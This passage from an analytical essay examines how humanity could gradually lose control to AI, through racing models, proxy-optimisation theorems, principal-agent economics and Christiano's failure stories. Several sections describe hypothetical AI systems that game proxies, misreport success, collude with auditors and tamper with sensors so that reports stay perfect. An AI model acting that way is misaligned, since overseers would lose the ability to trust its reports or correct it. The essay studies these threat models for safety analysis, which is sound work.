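At a savings rate of 95%, the person keeps 69% of their original share, and the economy would have to grow about 28 million-fold before the share fell by half. So Christiano's example supports his case better than he claimed. But someone who saves 50% keeps only about 1% of their original share. The dispute therefore depends on how much it costs to keep human aims.

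Even the person who saves 50% becomes about a hundred times richer, because the economy has grown so much. That is plenty for food, houses and leisure, but it may not be enough to defend themselves against people whose wealth has grown 10,000-fold, or to outbid them for land. Christiano noted that taxes already transfer much more from high savers to low savers than his example requires, and that war usually takes wealth away much faster.

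Critch agreed that supporting humans would require very little in the long run, but worried about the early period, when several societies are racing and speed matters most. Suppose societies A and B both want to preserve human values, but a group within A starts to favour efficient business over those values. The change is too small to alarm the leaders of either society. It makes A more productive, so B lets a similar group grow to keep up. Many such changes could add up to a large one before anyone negotiates a limit.

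The formula also applies when human checks slow growth. If they reduce a society's growth rate by a fraction d while its rival grows by a factor of G, the society's size relative to the rival is multiplied by G^(−d). After the rival has grown 10,000-fold, a society whose checks slow growth by 4% has 69% of its original relative size, and one whose checks halve growth has 1%.

Christiano asked why people who want power for its own sake would outcompete people who care about human flourishing but still invest to gain influence. Critch answered that simple goals are easier to bargain over, so the parts of each society that maximise production would cooperate so well that they would overwhelm the societies they came from. Christiano objected that American manufacturers who freely shared their methods with Chinese ones would do worse than those who sold their methods.

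That objection seems right, because firms that compete for profit have the same difficulty in cooperating as anyone else. But Critch's argument about speed doesn't depend on their cooperation. A company that waits for its directors to think loses time, however much it invests. The loss might be small if the directors only have to set broad aims, and very large if they have to understand each important decision. Neither side estimated how often people would need to step in, so we can't tell from the savings example how strong the pressure would be.

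### Two teams, one of which insists on human control

David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, proposed a simpler model in a 2025 discussion with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. In his model, two teams of humans and AI systems, A and B, start with the humans in charge. The people in A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The people in B ask for the same, on the condition that they stay in charge. Whichever team has more power when the week ends survives. Krueger predicted that A would survive and that its humans would no longer be in charge.

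If the teams start out equal, B can't do better than A, because A can use any plan B can, as well as plans that remove humans from control. But this doesn't show how much worse B does. Keeping humans in charge could reduce B's power by 50% or by a tenth of 1%, and B would be eliminated either way because only the stronger team survives.

Greenblatt asked why both teams couldn't survive, and whether B would keep losing ground or only lose it once. To make the outcome less sensitive to small differences between the teams, he supposed that B starts anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, with every starting point in that range equally likely. If alignment is already solved, B's AI can seek power as A's does and still defer to humans on how to use the resources in the long run. B then has almost a 50% chance of winning, even if the winner takes everything.

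If alignment isn't solved, B might spend a month on safety work that A skips. B then wins the race only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a one-in-three chance. Greenblatt guessed that a month's work might have a 50% chance of success, so B would win with its humans still in control one time in six. This is much lower than 50%, but the loss happens only once. Greenblatt thought that after this work B's AI systems might actively help keep humans in power and align their successors.

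The result changes if B has to pay again for each new generation of AI. Suppose that B needs an extra month every time. Even if all its safety work succeeded, its chance of winning would fall from one in three after the first delay to one in six after the second, and to zero after the third. So there are two separate assumptions in this dispute, one about how long the alignment tax lasts and the other about what happens to the loser:

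| | The weaker team survives | The weaker team is eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| B pays the tax once | B's share falls and then stays level | B survives if its lead is larger than the delay |
| B pays the tax repeatedly | B's share keeps shrinking while the economies grow | B eventually loses |

The difference is large even if both teams survive. Suppose they start with equal wealth. If B loses 10% of its wealth once and then grows as fast as A, it keeps about 47% of their combined wealth. If B instead grows 10% more slowly than A, it has about 28% when A has grown 10,000-fold, and about 14% when A has grown 100 million-fold.

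Krueger expected a lasting tax mainly because strong evidence that an AI system is aligned would stay very expensive, and it would be irresponsible to trust even a perfectly aligned system without that evidence. Teams that release a system because it seems aligned will then beat teams that wait for the evidence. An aligned system may also offer its owners a successor that has only a 90% chance of being aligned but would let them win if it is. Owners who are afraid of losing may accept. If they accept seven such offers and the risks are independent, the chance that every successor was aligned is below 50%.

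Greenblatt's case for a one-time tax depends on AI systems helping to solve later alignment problems at little extra cost. That could happen if the first aligned systems are good enough at this work and their owners have reason to trust them. It is less likely if each generation is much harder to check than the last, or if the systems are better at building successors than at judging them.

Keeping humans in control is also different from keeping them employed. Another participant compared a company that spends $10,000 a month on one human and five automated workers with one that spends the same on ten automated workers. An investor would prefer the second company. Greenblatt accepted that everyone might quickly lose their jobs, but he argued that if alignment were solved, some humans could still keep control and could cheaply keep everyone else alive. The investor in the example is human,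 and the fully automated company may still do what its investors want.

Greenblatt also doubted that people need to coordinate to keep power in human hands. He thought that if AI systems are aligned, it may be enough for shareholders, directors and officials to each protect their own position. He granted that these separate efforts could in principle harm other people so much that humans as a whole lost power, but he saw no very plausible case for this. In a comment under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, someone who co-wrote the paper by Kulveit and colleagues replied that even fully aligned personal AI representatives might fail to solve important collective action problems in people's favour.

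Krueger's model shows how competition could remove human control, but it doesn't show that the people in team A wanted to keep it. Greenblatt pointed out that if they did want to keep it, the two teams could in principle agree to slow down. Failing to agree would then be a coordination failure. If the people in team A simply didn't care who was in charge, team B would have lost a conflict over values instead.

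### Models and experiments on racing

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) uses a formal model to show that competition can lead firms to automate more than they would like. In the model, automation saves a firm money but reduces demand for every firm's products. Suppose there are ten firms, and automating one task saves a firm 2 but costs the ten firms a total of 5 in lost sales. The firm that automates bears only a tenth of that loss, or 0.5, so it gains 1.5 while the other nine lose 4.5. If adjustment costs nothing, every firm automates whatever the others do. When all ten automate one task each, each firm saves 2 but loses 5 in sales, which leaves it 3 worse off than if none had automated.

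With these numbers, three competing firms are enough for all of them to automate even though it leaves them all worse off. A single company that owned them all would not automate, because it would bear the whole loss. Separate firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, so talking to each other doesn't help them. Critch describes the same kind of problem, but the firms in this model lose profits rather than control.

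*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) is more relevant to the loss of control. It argues that people who each find it sensible to rely on AI can together lower the standards everyone uses to judge what is true. Without communication or norm-setting institutions, the result is a prisoner's dilemma that becomes hard to leave. Shared standards for using AI could prevent this by binding individual users. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often this happens.

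There is some experimental evidence that people take more risks when their rivals do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people and had them choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step. An unsafe choice moved them forward 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff, but it also raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

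Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose the unsafe option less often when the maximum risk was higher. They found no significant difference between maximum risks of 60% and 90%, and players' attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people, and the clearest was that players were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had just made one. In the fullest analysis, an opponent's unsafe choice multiplied the odds by about 1.8.

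The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safely, the one who was further ahead was less likely to switch to the unsafe option, but this result was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. Being ahead did not have this effect on players who had just made an unsafe choice. These findings were exploratory, so another experiment would have to test them before anyone could rely on them heavily.

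Unlike in Critch's story, an unsafe choice in the experiment endangered only the player who made it, and nobody gave up control to a machine. So the experiment supports the claim that people copy a rival's risky behaviour, but it doesn't show that they would hand over decisions they wanted to keep. AI systems that make such choices for people might behave differently. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that leading language models follow more extreme policies than people do in idealised AI races. It also warns that a model can misunderstand the state of the game and still make unsafe choices about as often as people do.

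Delegating to machines can also make people more cooperative. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which members of a group had to contribute enough money to reach a shared target. Groups cooperated more when artificial agents played for them, following strategies that the participants had set in advance. Participants who could revise these strategies still aimed for the target, and they seemed less discouraged by a bad first round than people who played for themselves. But the gains were very unequal, and most participants said they would rather have played for themselves. The experiment required them to use the agents, so their answers don't show whether they would have given up control to keep up with a rival.

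## Would a fully united humanity still drift?

Competition can push people to give up control, but a proxy can do great damage even without competition. Suppose a single government that acts for all of humanity divides 10 units of effort between two goods: x, which is easy to measure (such as factory output), and y, which is hard to measure (such as how well people understand their own society). An extra unit of either good matters more when that good is scarce, so let the true value of a division be ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm. The government can't measure y, so it has an AI system raise x.

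The system moves one unit from y to x in each period. If the government starts with 2 units of x and 8 of y, the true value changes like this:

| Period | x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 3.04 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 3.18 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 3.18 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 3.04 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 7 | 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| Just before 8 | 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

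Factory output rises the whole time. For three periods the proxy serves people well, but after that the true value falls, slowly at first and then without limit as y approaches zero.

Regular reviews could prevent this. Suppose the government starts at the best point, (5, 5), and restores that balance every three periods. The worst point it reaches is (8, 2), with a value of 2.77. If it waits five periods, y has run out by the first review. A faster system needs more frequent reviews because it moves further between them. At two units a period, y would run out halfway through the third period, so a review every three periods would come too late. Rivalry might tempt a government to review less often, but a government without rivals can also get the interval wrong.

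The loss in this example is unlimited only because the value function has no floor, and the review works only if someone can observe y. A reviewer could find y here by subtracting x from 10, but nobody knows the corresponding total for a real society or has a full list of the goods that belong in it.

### One human and one robot

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved general results of this kind. In their model, a human cares about L attributes of the world, and the human's utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The human gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps raising the proxy as far as resources allow. The robot has no other goal, so it fits the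 premise that no AI system seeks power.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a stable state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute a little more and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes.

This need not be bad, because the minimum might be tolerable. Their second theorem gives conditions under which utility eventually falls below a given level u, however low, whichever attributes the proxy includes and however the robot raises the proxy. For every utility level, the feasible states worth at least that much must form a compact set, which here means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than that level. At least one attribute missing from the proxy must also have a low enough minimum. The two-good example meets these conditions if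 its attributes are ln x and ln y, since ln y falls without limit as y approaches zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The best total is 20, with 5 of each. If no attribute can fall below zero, a system that maximises the sum of revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

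Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has only one human, and they leave the problem of combining several people's preferences to future work. That human could represent all of humanity acting as one, so in the model, the bad outcome still occurs when humanity is fully united.

Adding the missing attributes to the proxy may not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses a similar model and finds a condition under which even a proxy that depends on every attribute can be catastrophic. In the two-good example, suppose the government learns to measure y and has the system maximise 1.01x + y. The weights are almost equal, but a unit of x always adds slightly more than a unit of y, so the system moves everything to x. If the government instead used 1.01 ln x + ln y, the system would stop at about 5.02 units of x, and the slightly wrong weight would do almost no harm. A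 proxy has to reflect that a good matters more as it gets scarcer, which may be harder to measure than the amount of the good.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. One is to build a robot that leaves every attribute outside the proxy unchanged. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting things nobody has listed. The other is for the human to check the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) draws the same lesson from economics, where people often sign a contract they know is incomplete and plan to renegotiate it once they know more.

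If the robot might waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. But if it lowers one attribute only to raise another, the human can do better by having it raise the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. In the two-good example, that is the scarcer good, so the government should have the robot raise x until the two are equal, then stop or switch to y. This is sure to help as long as the same attributes still matter most in every state the robot can reach before the next review. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe this condition as the robot not changing the world too quickly for people to react. They also assume that at every review the human sees the state of the world, including the attributes that were too hard to put in the proxy.

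### How bad does it have to get?

The philosopher Sven Neth agrees in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that maximising a proxy often ends badly, but argues that compactness doesn't explain why. In one of his examples, people care about happiness and beauty but measure only happiness. This is equivalent to dividing 20 units between the two, with at least 1 unit of each. The true value is the sum of their base-2 logarithms. Maximising happiness always leads to 19 units of happiness and 1 of beauty, which is worth about 4.25. People who start with 8 units of each, worth 6, end up worse off. People who start with 4 of each, worth 4, end up slightly better off, because the minimum protects the last unit of beauty. Compactness holds in both cases.

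Neth also thinks compactness is too strong a condition, since it rules out any value function with a lower bound. Things can surely go wrong even if there is a limit to how bad they can get. A referee made a similar point in the NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), summarizing the theorem roughly as the claim that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if arbitrarily bad states exist.

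Neth's replacement is a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. By the first theorem, maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than when they started, though perhaps not much worse.

The weaker condition is enough for the question about humanity, because an existential catastrophe requires only a large loss that people can't undo, not an unlimited fall in utility. Suppose the missing attribute is people's ability to steer their own future. Actual Balance then means that no amount of wealth, health or comfort would make up for losing that ability completely. Many people would accept this, and the usual definition of existential catastrophe comes close to assuming it. Someone willing to exchange control for comfort would reject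 it, and for them the same outcome might be an improvement.

In other work, too, the harm depends on circumstances. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats a proxy as an imperfect measure of the true goal. When optimisation picks out only the highest scores, the result depends on how common extreme errors are compared with extreme values of the goal. As extreme errors become more common, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful, and in the worst case the harm has no limit. But when teaching and exam coaching follow the same bell curve, selecting for higher exam scores still finds schools that teach better. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise warns against assuming that every proxy becomes harmful or that stronger optimisation always makes things worse.

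These results show that a proxy can do great harm without rivalry, but not how likely that harm is or how soon it would come. Neth points out that the theorems concern the long run and give no rate. If optimizing a proxy took ten thousand years to use up the things it leaves out, people would have plenty of time to replace the proxy.

### Paying for what is easy to measure

Economists reached a similar conclusion about people thirty years earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The contractor is happy to do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how to divide it, but finds any work beyond that amount a burden.

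If the homeowner offers a bonus for finishing on time, the contractor is paid extra for speed but not for care, so he puts all his effort into speed, however small the bonus. If the job is worthless without some care, the best contract pays a fixed fee and no bonus. Earlier theories had explained weak incentives by workers' dislike of risk, but Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the fixed fee is best even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

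The homeowner has no competitors, and the contractor isn't trying to take over the house. The harm comes entirely from rewarding one part of a job when another part is hard to see. Holmström and Milgrom make the same argument about teachers. If pay depends on test scores, teachers may neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking, and writing and speaking skills. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) used this example to explain Holmström's share of that year's economics prize.

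They suggest that an employer can weaken the incentive, or split the job so that one person does the work that is easy to measure and another does the rest. A united humanity could try both, for example by using AI to run warehouses and leaving schools and courts to people.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the theory to AI systems, but the first remedy, a fixed fee, is hard to transfer. It works because the contractor would do a decent job without a bonus. An AI system that learned its behaviour only by raising a score may have no such habit, so people would have to find another way to get it to work on the parts of the job they can't measure, which is the alignment problem again. Splitting the job works only if the two parts are separate, and in the two-good example they aren't, because every unit of x comes out of y.

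### A competent society that still loses control

Homeowners and governments in these models do very little to protect themselves. People do much more in Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, where they repeatedly repair their measures as AI takes over the economy. In the story, society handles AI more competently than Christiano expects, but alignment is somewhat harder and the outcome is worse. He put the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these three points.

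Some steps in the story need rivalry between people, and others need only measurement that fails:

| Step in the story | Does it need rivalry? |
|---|---|
| Investors are afraid of missing out and the United States is afraid of falling a few years behind China, so automation goes as fast as it can | Yes |
| People can no longer tell whether a factory design or an investment argument is good, so they judge by results | No |
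| A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist | No |
| People penalise fraud that comes to light later, and add audits, cameras and satellites | No |
| People still understand enough to shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would give up its military power | Yes |
| Drones threaten to steal, kidnap and extort, until new rules make attacks traceable | It needs hostile people, but not rival states |
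| States sign treaties and regulate automated companies, but nobody understands how the rules work | No |
| Some AI watchdogs always report danger and others always report safety, so people stop listening | No |
| Machines tamper with the sensors, and the reports stay perfect | No |

Rivalry determines how fast the drift moves at the start and stops people from reversing it in the middle. The steps in which people lose track of what is going on could still occur under a single government, because it too would have factories it couldn't understand and auditors it couldn't check.

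The treaties are the most interesting step for the unity test because states successfully coordinate to negotiate, keep and improve them. But people can no longer tell what the treaties do. Their only evidence that the treaties work is that nobody seems to be dying, and scholars study them much as they would study a complicated organism. A world government would have the same difficulty understanding its own laws.

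Christiano also denied that the disaster comes from well-meaning machines interfering with one another. Each machine looks for a plan that people will later judge to have gone well, and together the machines produce a world that appears to have gone well.

But a "no" in the table means only that a step could happen without rivalry, not that it would happen as fast or at all. In the story, the world takes about three years to go from slightly strange to changing too fast for anyone to follow. Christiano thought much slower progress would be significantly less scary, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems. Rivalry is a large part of the reason they lack that time.

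The ending also depends on people being unable to understand a warning. One reader asked why a security system wouldn't earn a large reward by exposing the plan to tamper with the cameras. Christiano replied that if people could understand such a warning, they would train systems to give it. The plan must therefore look harmless even after someone has pointed out everything that could be wrong with it. He said this was one of the main ways the story was more pessimistic than what he expected to happen.

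### A solution or a stopgap?

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Shulman thought Christiano's essay gave readers the false impression that no robot armies would be involved. He thought AI systems with bad goals would end up in control of military force, and that even a united humanity couldn't fight back after that. Christiano answered that things would probably go wrong well before robots could defeat a united humanity, since there are easier ways to fail than to lose a war. But he worried about stressing this, because "it makes unity and stability seem like a solution rather than a stopgap".

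This remark is only weak evidence. The two were discussing how to describe the scenarios to the public, especially what a military takeover would look like, which Christiano regarded mainly as a Part II concern. He didn't argue there that a united humanity would still experience proxy drift. But his reason for calling unity a stopgap applies to Part I as well, because unity doesn't give anyone a way to measure what the proxies leave out or to build systems that pursue it.

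But a stopgap can be worth a great deal. A united humanity would have three advantages that rival states lack.

A fully united humanity would have no enemy to overtake it, so it could leave AI out of government for fifty years while people studied how such systems behave. In the two-good example, halving the system's speed raises the worst point between reviews held every three periods from 2.77 to 3.12.

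A world government could test for drift by letting AI systems run the services of twenty cities, leaving twenty similar cities alone, and comparing them over a decade using slow methods such as long interviews and surprise inspections. A state that expected a rival to pull ahead within a year couldn't wait that long.

A united humanity could also reverse course. To keep that option open, it could pay people to keep practising skills that machines had made uneconomic, keep the old factories in working order, and hold regular drills in which a city runs without AI. In a competitive market, a firm that paid for these precautions could be undercut by rivals that didn't. A single owner of the whole economy would have no rivals, so it could treat the expense as insurance.

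Christiano, too, thought that unity might well be enough in practice, as long as people used the time it gave them. When a reader of the 2021 story suggested using AI negotiators to arrange an international pause while people still understood enough to stop, he replied that this wasn't infeasible and "may be the easiest way to avoid this failure". He also listed a strong and competent world government among the things that could have prevented the disaster.

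Unity has one disadvantage. When countries do things differently, people can compare the results and copy what works. A world government that introduced the same AI system everywhere would have nothing to compare it with, and no foreign critics with a reason to expose its failures. It would have to protect some differences on purpose, as in the experiment with the cities.

### When is time enough?

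Going slowly isn't enough by itself. If the system in the two-good example moves half a unit per period instead of one, and nobody checks y, y runs out after ten periods instead of five. The extra five periods help only if people use them to learn how to measure y, or to build a system that protects y without needing a measure of it.

The knowledge also has to arrive early enough. Suppose the government goes back to one unit a period and reviews the balance every three periods, but its evidence about y is always three periods old. At the first review it sees (5, 5) and finds nothing wrong, but the true position is already (8, 2). By the second review, in period 6, y has been gone for a period. The same schedule worked well when the evidence was up to date. Delays like this are likely for the goods that are hardest to measure. For example, it might take a generation to find out that children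 who learned everything from AI tutors can't run a country without them.

So time is enough if people's understanding improves faster than the system changes, and if they can still restore what they have lost when they discover the loss. A united humanity has a lot of influence over both. It can keep the system from changing until understanding catches up, which no single competitor can do. Shulman's view of alignment suggests that this wait might not have to be very long, because it has to last only until people have AI systems they can trust to help. He expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it at once to make better-aligned AI and to undo most of the manipulation that earlier systems had caused. But he also thought that if people had already lost the power to reverse things, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future.

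Even a united humanity might not know that it needed to wait. Neth considers a simple rule for people who can't measure true value but can tell whether it is going up or down. They use the best proxy they have, stop when things get worse, and look for a better one. This is much easier than measuring every attribute. But Neth points out that even the direction may be hard to see, because the effects may come late and something else, such as a natural disaster, may be making life worse at the same time.

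The table at the start of this section shows another problem with the rule. Anyone who ended a trial after three periods would correctly conclude that it had succeeded. In the next period, true value falls by only 0.04, which is easy to miss or to blame on something else. The losses then grow to 0.13, 0.27 and 0.58. The decline is hardest to notice when the mistake is easiest to correct, and by the time it is obvious, most of y is gone. The government could also point to several periods of real improvement and to factory output that had never stopped rising.

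A trial in twenty cities might also miss the danger because, if the AI systems there fail, people can bring in engineers and officials from elsewhere. That is no longer possible once the whole world depends on the same systems. People's inability to manage without AI would appear only after the trial had succeeded and the government had extended it to everyone.

To stop in time, people would have to understand the system well enough to predict that it would go wrong later, because the results so far would give them no reason to stop. At the end of the 2021 story, Christiano writes that people can really improve their sensors only by having new ideas and by anticipating problems through thought. The people in the story can't do this fast enough because the automated world is changing so quickly. A united humanity could choose to slow that change, but it would have to do so while the evidence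 still looked good.

If AI systems could cure diseases and end poverty, each year of waiting would also mean preventable deaths, and the better the early results were, the harder it would be to argue for another decade of tests. Even without rivals who would go ahead anyway, a united humanity might proceed because the benefits were real and nobody could yet show the harm. If it then gave up something it couldn't restore, it would have lost control without any coordination failure.

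## Can people hold formal authority without controlling outcomes?

A united humanity that followed a proxy for too long would still own every factory and hold every public office. The sociologist Max Weber distinguished the right to give an order from the chance that anyone will obey it, and *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) applies this distinction to AI agents. Even obedience doesn't guarantee control, because a system can carry out an order exactly and still produce something nobody wanted.

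### Four parts of effective control

People have effective control if outcomes vary with what they want and they can tell what is happening, choose among real alternatives, and reverse a decision without losses they can't bear. Any of these conditions can fail while everyone keeps their legal powers.

Suppose voters in a city replace a mayor who favours roads with one who favours buses. Both mayors get their transport plans from the same AI system, which its developers trained to raise average traffic speed, and neither knows enough to change what it proposes. The election is fair and the new mayor signs the plan freely, but the streets would look the same if the other candidate had won, so outcomes no longer vary with what voters want. If the system also persuaded voters to like fast roads, they would get what they wanted but still wouldn't control the outcome, because the system would have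 changed their wants to fit the plan.

People can also lose track of what is happening. A health minister might tell an AI system to shorten waiting lists, and the system might do it by sending patients for repeat tests that take them off the list. The minister could cancel the scheme at any time but sees no reason to, because every report shows shorter waits.

An option can become unavailable even if no one forbids it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain control of a decision even if managers still give final approval. For example, a town council that asks such a system for ways to save money might get three plans that all close the library. The council has the authority to write a fourth plan, but it no longer employs anyone who could work out the costs.

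Finally, a decision may become too disruptive to reverse. A government might have the legal right to switch off the AI system that runs its electricity grid, and know how to do it. But if the engineers who used to run the grid have retired, switching the system off could leave the country without power for weeks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes this kind of dependence as weakening control without removing formal authority.

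Of these parts, information, alternatives and reversibility matter because a steward might stop being loyal. Someone with a perfectly loyal steward gets what they want without reading the accounts, having another steward to turn to, or being able to dismiss this one.

### Why people approve what they can't judge

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) showed how someone can keep the right to make decisions but lose control over them. They call the right formal authority and the control real authority. For instance, shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

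In their model, a principal has the final say over which project to carry out, and an agent looks for projects on her behalf. All the projects look alike until someone investigates. The best one earns the principal B and doing nothing earns her 0, but some projects are so bad that she would never pick a project at random. She has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the agent has probability e of learning it.

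In a simple version, only the principal's favourite project and the agent's favourite are worth considering. They are the same project with probability a. If they differ, the agent's favourite earns the principal nothing.

A principal who is informed picks her own favourite. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his favourite, and she approves it because it earns her aB on average, which is better than nothing. Before subtracting the cost of her own investigation, she therefore gets an average of

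B[E + (1 − E)ea].

Suppose that E is 0.05 and e is 0.95, which might describe a minister who can judge one proposal in twenty from an AI system that nearly always has something to propose. The system's choice then settles about 90% of decisions:

| Chance that interests agree (a) | Principal's payoff | Payoff if she refuses whatever she can't judge | Value of being informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.86B | 0.05B | 0.15B |
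| 0.5 | 0.50B | 0.05B | 0.53B |
| 0.2 | 0.23B | 0.05B | 0.81B |

The system proposes whatever scores best, and a is the chance that this is also what people want, so proxy drift corresponds to a fall in a. When a falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the principal loses almost three-quarters of her payoff, but approving the proposals is still better for her than doing nothing. She keeps all her rights and approves proposals through the same procedure as before.

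This model has only one principal, and she has no rivals. A united humanity could be in her position, so the loss doesn't require a coordination failure. But disunity can make it worse. If a hundred partners share the profits equally, each gets only a hundredth of the benefit of checking a proposal, and each may leave the checking to the others. Aghion and Tirole find that this reduces checking overall unless the burden of checking rises very steeply with effort.

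A principal who knew that *a* had fallen would want to investigate more, because being informed would be worth 0.81B instead of 0.15B. Her payoff stays low only if she hasn't noticed the fall or if learning more takes too much effort. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency both make principals more likely to approve proposals without scrutiny. An official who works 40 hours a week can spend two hours on each of 20 proposals, but only 72 seconds on each of 2,000.

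The result also depends on how much a bad proposal can harm the principal. Aghion and Tirole point out that her authority becomes completely ineffective only because she always likes the agent's favourite project at least as much as no project. Suppose instead that a proposal she doesn't want gives her a loss of L. She should then approve proposals she can't judge only if aB is greater than (1 − a)L. This means L must be below 9B when a is 0.9, and below 0.25B when a is 0.2.

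So if bad proposals can be disastrous, her right to refuse is valuable again, as long as she knows *a*. If L equals B and she believes *a* is still 0.9, she expects 0.77B and keeps approving. If *a* is really 0.2, she gets −0.49B. She could demand evidence that a proposal isn't harmful, but this protects her only if she can check the evidence.

### Investors and voters

Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes investors whose advisers merely persuade them that they have changed the world. These investors are principals who wrongly believe that a is high. Suppose an investor pays to clean up a river and receives glowing reports while the river stays dirty. The investor can easily reverse the decision by stopping payment at any time. They can also switch advisers, although the others may be no better if they also compete to leave clients satisfied. The investor lacks control mainly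 because they don't know the river is still dirty, so being able to stop paying or switch advisers doesn't help them.

The investor could easily fix this case by sending someone to test the water. A fix would be much harder if the aim were to make a country's politics wiser, because nobody has a simple test for that, and the investor might have to rely on another AI system to judge the result.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a state in which people still vote and are sovereign in name, but the important decisions no longer depend on citizens or even on politicians. Politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. People can question a human official, but an AI system's reasons may be too complex for them to review, and any review may depend on more AI. Unlike the investors, citizens don't have to be deceived to lose influence. They might understand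 that they have lost it and still have no party that could govern differently.

A minister's approval would then be what *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) calls a ceremonial checkpoint. The paper also warns that people may be held responsible for outcomes they couldn't meaningfully control. Holding ministers responsible in this way could hide the change, because voters would go on blaming and replacing them as if ministers had made the decisions.

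Sometimes control has only moved to other people. *The Authority Resolution Framework* argues that an AI agent with no ambition is a perfect instrument for whoever sets its objective, its permitted actions and the data it relies on. If a few engineers could make the city's planning system favour buses, control would have passed from voters to engineers, but humans would still have it. However, if the engineers chose traffic speed as the objective because they couldn't measure what makes a good street, they may not get the city they want either.

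In Part II of his essay, where some AI systems seek influence, Christiano also imagines military leaders who give an order that nobody carries out. Systems that don't seek influence would more likely carry out the order and report success by whatever measure their developers had used in training.

### Control through votes and control through work

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between explicit and implicit control. People use explicit control deliberately, for example by voting, boycotting a company or striking. They have implicit control because a system can't run without them. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of gross domestic product and workers' pay is about 60%. Companies therefore have to make things people will buy and pay people to make them, even if nobody is trying to steer the economy.

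People have implicit control over the state because soldiers and officials can refuse orders. They even have some control over culture, because an ideology that destroys the communities that believe in it tends to disappear with them. This limit would no longer apply to an ideology that AI systems could spread by themselves.

Explicit control, such as the right to vote or strike, often depends on implicit control, which people have because institutions need their work and cooperation. A strike has no force against a company that needs no workers, and a government that loses an election has more reason to leave office if the army would refuse to keep it there. So people could keep the right to vote and to strike while both became less effective. States funded by oil revenue instead of taxes offer some evidence about this.

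But slave-owning societies depended heavily on the work of people who had no say in how those societies were run. Being needed gives people control only if they can bear the consequences of refusing to work. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger for democracies, where people can usually quit or strike, than for states that already force people to work.

A great advantage of implicit control is that people can often use it without organising. A thousand clerks can each quietly decline to enforce a cruel rule. If machines enforce the rule instead, those who object have to build a campaign, win an election and make sure the machines follow the new policy. Losing implicit control therefore makes people depend more on acting together, even if they are no worse at it than before.

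### Losing influence while getting richer

People can lose their say in what happens while keeping or improving their standard of living, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, they may also be unable to meet their basic needs or protect their basic freedoms.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People get richer, but AI systems make most economic decisions | People can't afford land, energy or other necessities |
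| Culture | Human culture flourishes but has little influence on where culture as a whole is going | People can't follow most of culture, or become a resource in ideological battles they don't understand |
| State | Crime falls and services improve, but citizens can't influence policy | People live under rules they can't understand, and the state treats their involvement as a security risk |

Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, but their cultures are marginal in the states they live in.

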